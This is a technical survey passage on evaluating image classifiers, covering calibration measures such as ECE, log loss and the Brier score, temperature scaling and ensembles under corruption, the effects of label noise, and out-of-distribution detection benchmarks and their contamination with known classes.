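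The search can pad these subsets with images that every model gets right, because such images change all the models' scores equally and have almost no effect on the correlation. The 77% therefore does not mean that better models do worse on three quarters of the X-rays. Wrong labels may also enlarge the subsets, since a better model is more likely to contradict them. The evidence for a spurious cue is stronger where the images in a subset share a recognisable feature. Certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs were modestly more frequent in the X-ray subset than in the full set (68% against 61%).

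Zero-shot vision-language models kept a positive correlation on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00 depending on the dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because these models had trained on neither the "clean" nor the "shifted" images, or possibly on both, so the distinction may not apply to them.

This search did not include any of the four ImageNet test sets. Extending it to them would also take more models than the 204 that Taori and colleagues tested in their 2020 survey. The correlation stabilized only after 610 models on one dataset and 1,010 on another.

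## Calibration of stated confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class, and the classifier is calibrated if this number matches how often it is right. If confidence falls along with accuracy on new images, users could notice the drop in accuracy even when nobody could have predicted it. A hospital with a calibrated classifier could pass every scan below a chosen confidence to a doctor and know roughly how many errors to expect among the rest.

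### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the test predictions into bins by confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. For n predictions in bins B₁ to B_M,

ECE = sum over all bins of (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy in B_m − mean confidence in B_m|,

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in the bin. Here is an example with 100 predictions:

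| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.07, or 7%. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins hide real miscalibration because some of the overconfidence cancels against the underconfidence. With a single bin, the mean confidence is 84% and the accuracy 79%, so the ECE is only 5%. Narrow bins add chance deviations to the total. With 100 bins of one prediction each, every bin has an accuracy of 0 or 1, and the ECE is about 27% if each prediction has the mean confidence of its row in the table.

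The chance deviations also distort comparisons between models. According to Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sampling noise in a bin with n_i images raises the expected squared gap by

(Var(A) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(A, C)) / n_i,

where A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. Var(A) is largest at an accuracy of 50%, so noise adds more to the scores of weak classifiers than to those of strong ones. In one family of ResNets, the number of bins alone decided whether the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated. Two ECE values are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same bins on test sets of similar size.

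A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. If the classifier in the example gave every prediction a confidence of 0.79, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence wouldn't help anyone identify the 21 wrong predictions. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the overall class frequencies for every image. On CIFAR-10 it would give each class 10% and be right 10% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated.

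### Log loss and the Brier score

Two other scores penalise such empty forecasts. Log loss, which most networks minimise in training, is −ln(p_y), where p_y is the probability given to the labelled class y. The Brier score is

(p₁ − t₁)² + (p₂ − t₂)² + … + (p_K − t_K)²,

where t is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. (Some papers also divide by the number of classes.) Lower is better for both.

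Suppose a network gives probabilities of 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for frog. If the label is "cat", the log loss is 0.14 and the Brier score is 0.03. If the label is "dog", they are 2.15 and 1.53. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 class 10% has an ECE of zero, but its log loss and Brier score are poor, at 2.30 and 0.90 on every image.

Both are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by giving the true probabilities. The Brier score also splits into parts:

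Brier score = reliability + uncertainty − resolution.

Reliability measures miscalibration. Uncertainty depends only on how common the classes are. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate images with different outcomes, and it is zero for a classifier that gives every image the same forecast.

Log loss penalises extreme confidence in a wrong class more heavily than the Brier score does. If a network puts all the remaining probability on one wrong class, lowering the labelled class's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the log loss from 4.6 to 6.9 but the Brier score only from 1.96 to 2.00. A few badly wrong predictions, or a few wrong labels, can therefore dominate the average log loss.

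Log loss and the Brier score both improve as accuracy rises, so neither measures calibration alone. Minderer and colleagues therefore fit a line that predicts each score from a model's error rate, and compare the residuals. Researchers now commonly report several measures together. The classification routine in the software library *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tracks accuracy, ECE, log loss and the Brier score throughout training. It can save a separate copy of the network at the best point for each measure, because these points often differ.

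### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

In 2017, the standard networks for CIFAR and ImageNet were badly overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured ECE with 15 bins of equal width, before and after a simple correction called temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Network | Error rate | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
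| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 (a 1998 design) | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 26.5% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 22.6% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |

On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 was right 72% of the time with an average confidence of roughly 89%. The older LeNet made far more errors but was much better calibrated.

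ResNet-110's low expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 partly reflects its low error rate. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a classifier that is overconfident in every bin cannot have an ECE above its error rate. ResNet-110's ECE was about three quarters of that maximum on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100, while ResNet-152's was a quarter on ImageNet.

Guo and colleagues trace the overconfidence to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the log loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss on the test images. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks trained with batch normalisation (a rescaling of values inside the network) or with weaker penalties on large weights. Guo and colleagues do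 not claim that these factors cause the problem.

Temperature scaling divides all the class scores by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)).

With class scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top softmax probability is 0.867 at temperature T = 1 and 0.665 at T = 2. Changing T keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues chose the T that gave the lowest log loss on held-out images, 5,000 for each CIFAR set and 25,000 for ImageNet. Finding T takes a fraction of a second.

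More flexible corrections did worse. One adjusts each class score using all the others, which takes about 10,000 parameters on CIFAR-100. It overfitted the held-out images and raised ResNet-110's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Another works class by class, replacing each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. This changed many predictions on ImageNet and raised ResNet-152's error rate from 22% to 48%. One number was enough because the networks were overconfident in much the same way across all classes.

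### Calibration as corruption grows

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out images and the test images come from the same distribution. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and measured calibration on copies of the test images with 16 kinds of computed corruption at five severities. They compared an unmodified network with several alternatives, including:

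- temperature scaling, with T fitted on clean images
- dropout, which switches off random units inside the network and averages the probabilities over 128 passes
- an ensemble of ten networks, trained from different random starting weights, whose probabilities are averaged.

The table gives the ECE across the 80 corrupted versions of each test set. A quarter of the versions had an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter had one above the upper quartile.

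| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

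Temperature scaling worked well under light corruption and beat the ensemble at the lower quartile on CIFAR-10. Under heavier corruption, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 18%, despite its good result on clean images. It still did better than no correction on both image datasets. On a third dataset, of online ad clicks, it slightly worsened the median Brier score.

Temperature scaling fails under heavy corruption because T stays fixed. T is fitted on clean images, so it corrects for the network's overconfidence on those images. The network can still score a wrong class well above the others on a heavily blurred photograph, and dividing the scores by the same T leaves it too confident. A higher T would suit the blurred photographs, but it would make the network underconfident on clean ones, and finding it would take labelled examples of the corruption.

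An ensemble can lower its confidence on the particular images where its networks disagree. If five of ten networks are sure that a blurred picture shows a cat and the other five are sure that it shows a dog, the average gives each class about 50%. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the gain came merely from having more weights, and found that single networks with twice as many filters per layer were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles, but they still require five times the computation of a single network for every prediction.

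ECE should be reported with a second score, as the results for dropout on ImageNet show. Dropout more than halved the median ECE, so its confidence matched its accuracy better. But its median Brier score was slightly worse than the unmodified network's (0.754 against 0.733), which means its predictions were less informative overall. The ensemble improved on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.667.

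Ovadia and colleagues also tested variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of just one. It was the best method under shift on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but they could not get it to work well on ImageNet. So a ranking of uncertainty methods on a small, easy dataset may not hold on a harder one.

### How later architectures changed the picture

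By 2021 the link between accuracy and overconfidence had weakened. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families. Without any correction, vision transformers, MLP-Mixer (which also has no convolutions) and BiT (large ResNets trained on extra data) were more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the networks of 2017. The transformers and MLP-Mixer kept an advantage after temperature scaling.

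As in the older finding, larger models within most families had a slightly higher ECE on clean images, along with a lower error rate. On heavily corrupted images, larger models in most families were instead better calibrated. Calibration got worse as corruption grew, as Ovadia and colleagues had found, but more slowly for transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families.

Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean images usually does not predict good calibration after a shift, whereas Minderer and colleagues found that it largely does, on test sets including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Their results may differ because Ovadia and colleagues compared methods applied to the same network, including temperature scaling, which tunes confidence directly to clean images, while Minderer and colleagues compared architectures. A model that is well calibrated without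 such tuning may well keep more of its calibration on new images.

More training data does not seem to explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of a BiT ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. They suspect the architecture, but this remains a guess because the model families also differ in other parts of their training.

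They also tested whether to choose a more accurate model or a better calibrated one. A larger BiT network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than a smaller one, but an ECE 0.9 points higher. In a simulated task, each model could decline to answer for a fixed penalty, and wrong answers carried a larger penalty. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless the models declined more than 70% of the images. The result depends on the penalties chosen, but gaps in ECE of a point or less matter little next to large gaps in accuracy.

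### Few errors and wrong labels

A classifier with 97% accuracy makes only 300 errors on the CIFAR-10 test set, which leaves few errors for checking its calibration at each confidence level. If it gives 200 images a confidence of around 0.65 and gets 130 of them right, the measured accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a real five-point gap between confidence and accuracy in that range could easily go unnoticed.

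Random variation also gives a perfectly calibrated classifier a nonzero ECE. If its confidences are all close to 97%, its ECE would be about 0.5% with 15 equally full bins and about 1.3% with 100. Real confidences vary more, which changes these figures, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between two strong CIFAR-10 networks is weak evidence that one is better calibrated. The problem is smaller on ImageNet, because a network with 85% accuracy makes 7,500 errors on the validation images.

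ImageNet's larger problem is its labels, about 12% of which are wrong by the Prague group's count. Consider a classifier that names the right object 95% of the time, always with a confidence of 95%. If wrong labels fall on images independently of its answers, it matches the label on only

0.95 × 0.88 = 0.836,

or about 84% of images. (It will very rarely match a wrong label by accident.) A perfectly calibrated classifier would seem overconfident by 11 points. Temperature scaling on such labels would reduce its confidence to around 84% and so make it underconfident about what the pictures show.

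Independence is a poor assumption for networks trained on ImageNet, whose training labels contain many of the same errors. EVA-02 repeated 61% of the wrong labels in Kisel and colleagues' study and gave a valid answer on 28% of those images. Suppose a classifier does the same on the whole 12% and is right on 97% of the other images. Then

match with the original labels = 0.88 × 0.97 + 0.12 × 0.61 = 0.927,

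valid answers = 0.88 × 0.97 + 0.12 × 0.28 = 0.887.

A classifier with an average confidence of 92.7% can seem well calibrated against the original labels but be overconfident by four points about what the pictures show. Wrong labels can make a good classifier look overconfident or hide real overconfidence, depending on how far it has learned the dataset's labelling habits. Guo, Ovadia, Minderer and their colleagues all measured confidence against the original labels, so their ImageNet figures may be distorted in both ways.

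The 54 CIFAR-10 labels that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed as doubtful hardly change average accuracy. They affect log loss more, because it heavily penalizes a network that confidently gives the right answer when the label is wrong.

### CIFAR-10H and divided human answers

A correct label is little guide to how confident a classifier should be about an image. If a blurry picture is labelled "cat", a network scores best by giving "cat" a probability of 100%, even though many people might see a dog. CIFAR-10H addresses this by providing the distribution of people's answers for each CIFAR-10 test image.

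Suppose 70% of people call a picture a cat and 30% call it a dog. Network A gives the same split, 0.70 and 0.30. Network B gives 0.99 and 0.01. Against the single label "cat", A's log loss is 0.36 and B's is 0.01, so B looks much better. To score against the people's answers, researchers can average the log loss over them:

A: −0.7 × ln(0.70) − 0.3 × ln(0.30) = 0.61

B: −0.7 × ln(0.99) − 0.3 × ln(0.01) = 1.39

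Now A is clearly better. This kind of score also makes better use of a small test set, because every image provides a target for the whole set of probabilities and the evidence no longer comes mainly from 300 errors.

Networks trained in the usual way are poor at reproducing how people's answers divide over an image. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), further training on people's answers lowered the loss against CIFAR-10H from around 0.5 to just under 0.3 for several architectures. Training on the average answers for each class lowered it only to about 0.36, so a good part of the gain came from information about individual images. CIFAR-10H covers only the CIFAR-10 test set, so anyone who trains on part of it has to test on other images.

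Hofman and colleagues used CIFAR-10H in 2026 to test methods that output a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, with a larger set indicating more doubt. Single labels allow only indirect tests of such sets, but CIFAR-10H lets researchers check directly whether a set contains the distribution of people's answers. A method could pass this check by returning huge sets, so Hofman and colleagues also measured their size. Methods whose sets contained this distribution more often generally produced larger sets.

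The human answers are a better target than one label, but they are not the true probabilities. Accidental clicks make an image look more ambiguous than it is. If 50 people judge a picture and 80% agree, that share has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. People may also be unsure about a tiny picture that contains enough detail for a network to classify it correctly, and the network's well-founded confidence of 99% would then count as overconfidence.

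### Tests of confidence in 2026

Much recent work tests whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical classifier whose "malignant" predictions are right 70% of the time and whose "benign" ones are right 80% of the time. If it reported a confidence of 0.7 for every malignant prediction and 0.8 for every benign one, it would be well calibrated, but a doctor could no longer tell a clear malignant case from a doubtful one.

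The proposed method, RefCal, first trains a network to place images of the same class close together in its internal features. It then fixes these features and trains a final layer with an existing calibration method. Ten such combinations were tested on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50. Compared with the existing method alone, RefCal lowered the ECE in eight cases and raised it in two, from 4.8% (the lowest in the comparison) to 8.5% and from 5.5% to 27.0%. Most RefCal versions were more accurate than the same methods without it.

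The temperature scaling baseline also looks weak. Temperature scaling raised the ordinary network's ECE from 5.95% to 8.00%, whereas Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of every modern CIFAR-100 network they tested to 2.3% or less. A different network or training recipe could explain some of this, but a temperature fitted on suitable held-out images should seldom make calibration that much worse. The gain over temperature scaling is therefore less convincing than the other gains.

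Selective prediction is a more practical test, in which a classifier can withhold an answer when its uncertainty is high. Hofman and colleagues had ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet reject a growing share of images, starting with the most uncertain, and measured accuracy on the rest. An ordinary single network did nearly as well as many of the specialised methods, and consistently better than methods that train the network to output a measure of evidence for each class. Comparison with an ordinary network is a useful check on claims for new uncertainty methods because it requires nothing extra.

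Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, extended selective prediction to images altered by an attacker. They compared adversarial training methods on clean, attacked and corrupted images, using the same architectures and data augmentations. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made confidence a worse guide to which predictions were wrong, so more of the remaining errors came with high confidence. A system that passes only low-confidence predictions to a person would let these errors through. RobustBench scores do not reveal this problem because they count all errors equally, regardless of confidence.

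Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that also limits how far an attack can shift the network's measure of evidence, and they report a better balance of robustness and uncertainty on CIFAR-10. The method belongs to the same broad family of evidence-based methods that did poorly in Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet test. That test used ordinary networks rather than adversarially trained ones, so the two results do not contradict each other, but an independent test of Sournac and colleagues' method on ImageNet would be worthwhile.

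## Detection of images outside the known classes

Calibration tests assume that every image belongs to one of the classifier's classes. A classifier in use will also receive images of other things, and it still has to assign them to one of its classes. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag these images so that a person can look at them or the system can decline to answer.

### The usual experiment and its baseline

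Researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, then mix the CIFAR-10 test images with images from another dataset, commonly SVHN (house-number digits cropped from street photographs) or CIFAR-100. A detection method gives every image a score, and the test measures how well the score separates the known images (CIFAR-10) from the unknown ones.

The standard baseline scores each image by the classifier's highest class probability and rejects images that score below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested this with photographs of scenes and random noise as the unknown images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 72% on the scenes and 77% on the noise, which is far too high for images outside its known classes. Known images usually scored even higher, however, so the score can still be used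 for detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as hard to beat.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Suppose five known images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four unknown images score 0.95, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40.

The most common measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known images that a detector accepts against the share of unknown images that it wrongly accepts, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. The example has 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs. Two known images score above 0.95, four above 0.70, and all five above 0.55 and 0.40, so

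AUROC = (2 + 4 + 5 + 5) / 20 = 80%.

Random scores would give 50%.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of unknown images that the detector accepts at the highest threshold that still accepts at least 95% of the known images. With five known images, the detector has to accept all five, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the four unknown images also pass, so the rate is 50%.

Some papers define this rate the other way round, as the share of known images that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown images. To catch all four unknown images in the example, the detector must flag every image that scores 0.95 or less, including three of the five known images, so the rate is 60%. The AUROC is 80% under either convention.

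Neither measure depends on how common unknown images are, but in practice this strongly affects what share of alarms are false. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of known images and 20% of unknown ones, and 100 of 10,000 incoming images are unknown. It will flag 80 unknown images and 495 known ones, so 86% of its alarms will be false. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported precision, the share of alarms that are correct, across all thresholds.

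### Near and far test sets

*Towards Open World Detection* (2025) divides the usual test sets for CIFAR networks into two groups. The "far" sets are SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenes. The "near" sets show objects of the same general kind as the known classes, and include the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Near sets are much harder to detect. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports that, for networks trained on CIFAR-100, several methods had by then reached an AUROC of nearly 99% against SVHN, while the best result against CIFAR-10 was about 85%.

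SVHN images differ from CIFAR images in low-level statistics such as colour, contrast and the amount of fine detail. A close-up of a digit typically has a few smooth areas of colour and some clean strokes, whereas a CIFAR photograph of a frog has leaves, skin and shadows. A score based only on fine detail could separate many SVHN images from CIFAR images without using any information about what they show. A high AUROC on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a detector would flag an unfamiliar animal.

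Using CIFAR-100 as the unknown set for CIFAR-10 largely removes this shortcut, because both sets come from 80 Million Tiny Images. But some classes in the two sets are hard to tell apart. CIFAR-10 was meant to exclude pickup trucks, but Fort and colleagues found very similar vehicles in its "truck" class and CIFAR-100's "pickup truck" class. They also found many vans in CIFAR-10's "automobile" class, and vans in CIFAR-100's "bus" class.

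In one test of a network trained on CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 images it placed closest to its own classes included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Fox and kangaroo are both CIFAR-100 classes, so the network was right to treat these images as known, but the test counted them as errors.

Fort and colleagues estimated human performance by having one of their team pick out the CIFAR-10 images from a random mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Over 3,780 images, this gave an AUROC of 95.9%. Their best network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 98.5% on the same pair of datasets, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the person, who could only answer yes or no. With yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of the share of known images accepted and the share of unknown images rejected. A person who could also rank doubtful images would probably score higher.

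### ImageNet classes in the supposed outsiders

Overlap is a much bigger problem for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes cover many everyday things. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) inspected 400 random images from each of the main test sets that researchers used as unknown images for ImageNet. They counted an image as known if an object from any ImageNet class was visible, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

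| Test set | Contents | Share showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | Other classes from the full ImageNet | 41.6% |
| Textures | Patterned surfaces | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied web photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Plants from 110 species | 2.5% |

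Sometimes a whole class in a test dataset overlaps with an ImageNet class. Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has "hay", and most of the fungi in Species belong to ImageNet's "mushroom" class. In other cases an image happens to contain an object from a known class, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 21,000 classes, after excluding the 1,000 classes of the contest set. They kept 2,000 images that a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes classified with high confidence. This selection has the same weakness as ImageNet-A's, since it targets one network's mistakes. It also favours contaminated images, because high confidence is justified when a picture does contain a known object. For example, the class "pickle" in ImageNet-21k overlaps with "cucumber" in ImageNet.

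Contamination of the test set with objects from known classes penalises good detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. "Orange" is an ImageNet class, and a vision transformer recognised the fruit with high confidence, which the test counted as a failure to reject an unknown image. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted the image as correctly rejected.

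The effect on the false-positive rate is easy to estimate. Let c be the share of supposedly unknown images that show a known class, a the share of these that the detector accepts, and f its true false-positive rate. Then

measured rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f.

For Species, c is 0.57. If a = 0.95, a perfect detector (f = 0) would have a measured rate of 54% and a detector with f = 0.20 would have a measured rate of 63%, so a real difference of 20 points would appear as 9 points. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed the contaminated images from their Species sample. The measured rate of one transformer fell by 25.6 points with the highest class probability as the score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, a better method, so the gap between them grew.

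### Method rankings on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a new test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They researched every class, inspected every image themselves, and removed any image that was doubtful or showed even part of a known object. They interpreted the ImageNet class names broadly. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because "orangutan" is one of the names of an ImageNet class, although the scientific name for that class covers only the Bornean species. While checking each image, they saw the five classes that a transformer rated most probable. This helped them remember the 1,000 classes, but it may have made them more likely to overlook known objects that the transformer missed.

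Many of the methods they compared use a network's features, the values in its last layer before the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest known class. If f(x) is the list of features for image x, μ_c the average for class c in training, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how features normally vary within a class, the squared distance is

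minimum over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis distance divides an image's deviation from the class average by the normal variation within classes, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where images of the same class differ little. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the training images as a whole. ViM combines features and class scores, and KNN uses the distance to the most similar training images.

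The table shows the average false-positive rate over NINCO's 64 classes, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. Lower is better.

| Method | Transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | ConvNeXt, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | ResNet-50, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 51.9% | 47.2% | 72.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 49.6% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 42.4% | 69.5% |
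| ViM | 32.6% | 41.5% | 78.6% |
| KNN | 62.7% | 51.8% | 77.9% |

The Mahalanobis distance nearly halves the transformer's errors but does worse than the simple baseline on the other two networks. A claim that one method beats another therefore needs results on several kinds of network.

For the same transformer, ViM was the best method on the older test sets, but the Mahalanobis distance was best on NINCO, and the relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth to second. The ranking of networks also changed. With the highest class probability as the score, transformers pre-trained with CLIP led on the older sets, but ConvNeXt overtook them on NINCO. Contamination may not explain all of these changes, because NINCO also contains different classes. The before-and-after comparison on the same Species images is better evidence that contamination itself distorts results.

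Averages over NINCO also hide large differences between classes. The transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, the best combination overall, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which look like bagels. NINCO has only about 92 images per class, so rates for single classes are rough, but these failures are much too large to be due to chance.

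Some methods that do well on natural photographs fail on much simpler images. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones such as a broken or covered camera might produce. ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black image as known, whereas the highest class probability rejected all of them.

### Forty methods on common terms

Results from different detection papers are often impossible to compare because the papers use so many combinations of networks and test sets. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, put more than 30 methods into one software package. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, expanded the package to about 40 methods and added many ImageNet results. They used the same base network for most methods on each dataset, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They also supplied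 a separate set of images from outside the known classes for tuning, because some earlier papers had tuned their methods on the test images.

No method won everywhere. The table gives the AUROC for a selection, averaged over the near or far test sets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
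| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| LogitNorm (changes the training loss) | 92.3% | 96.7% | 74.6% | 91.5% |
| ReAct (caps large feature values) | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH (removes most feature values) | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

Results on CIFAR-10 were a poor guide to results on ImageNet. Among the 19 methods that work on an already trained network and have near-out-of-distribution results for both datasets, KNN ranked first on CIFAR-10 and 15th on ImageNet, while ASH ranked 16th on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two datasets, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.28. The use of different networks for the two datasets may explain some of this. ASH and ReAct did much worse on transformers than on a ResNet-50, even when ImageNet was the known set for both.

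The near scores on ImageNet look low partly because of contamination. SSB-hard is one of the two near sets, and the other is NINCO. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images show known classes and a detector rightly scores them like other known images, its AUROC on those images is 50%. A detector that was perfect on the rest would reach only

0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50% = 79.2%

on SSB-hard, and 89.6% on average with a perfect score on NINCO. (OpenOOD uses slightly fewer SSB-hard classes than the version that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked, so the exact figures may differ.) The best near score in the comparison, 82.2% for ASH on a network trained with AugMix, is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it seems.

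Zhang and colleagues also tested whether detectors confuse an unfamiliar style with an unfamiliar class. They added corrupted images from ImageNet-C, renditions from ImageNet-R and new photographs from ImageNetV2 to the known images. A good detector should accept a blurred photograph of a dog, for example, because the dog still belongs to a known class. Most methods lost more than 10 points of AUROC on the near sets, and the method that uses the highest class probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A detector that does well on clean images could therefore reject many corrupted images that its network would have classified correctly.

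### Unknown classes seen in pre-training

Fort and colleagues used networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k to detect CIFAR-10 images as outside the classes of CIFAR-100, and raised the AUROC from 85% to 96%. They fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-100 before the test, without using any CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, highest class probability | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
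| BiT ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT ResNet-101, three times as wide | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Transformer on top of a ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

Even at 96.2%, the detector would have to flag 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images in order to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

Pre-training also changes what the test measures. ImageNet-21k contains cats, frogs, trucks and ships, so the supposedly unknown CIFAR-10 classes are not new to networks pre-trained on it. A network that has learned to tell trucks from buses can keep their features apart even if "truck" is no longer among its possible answers. The test then measures whether the network can separate familiar objects in its current classes from familiar objects outside them. This is useful if users are likely to submit ordinary objects that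 the system does not cover, but it gives much less information about how the system would handle something absent from all its training data.

Two other experiments by Fort and colleagues show how much knowledge of the unknown classes can improve detection. The best network's AUROC rose to 98.7% with one labelled example of each CIFAR-10 class, and to 99.5% with ten per class. CLIP, which matches images with captions, scored 69.5% when it had only the CIFAR-100 class names to choose from. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names, which makes detection much like ordinary classification, raised this to 94.7% without further training.

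It is still unclear how much of the gain from pre-training comes from having seen these classes. Exposure alone is not enough, since the smaller BiT network also trained on ImageNet-21k but did worse than the 85% that an earlier method reached without this pre-training. Labels seem to matter, as a transformer pre-trained without them reached 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one pre-trained with labels and stopped early to give similar accuracy on CIFAR-100.

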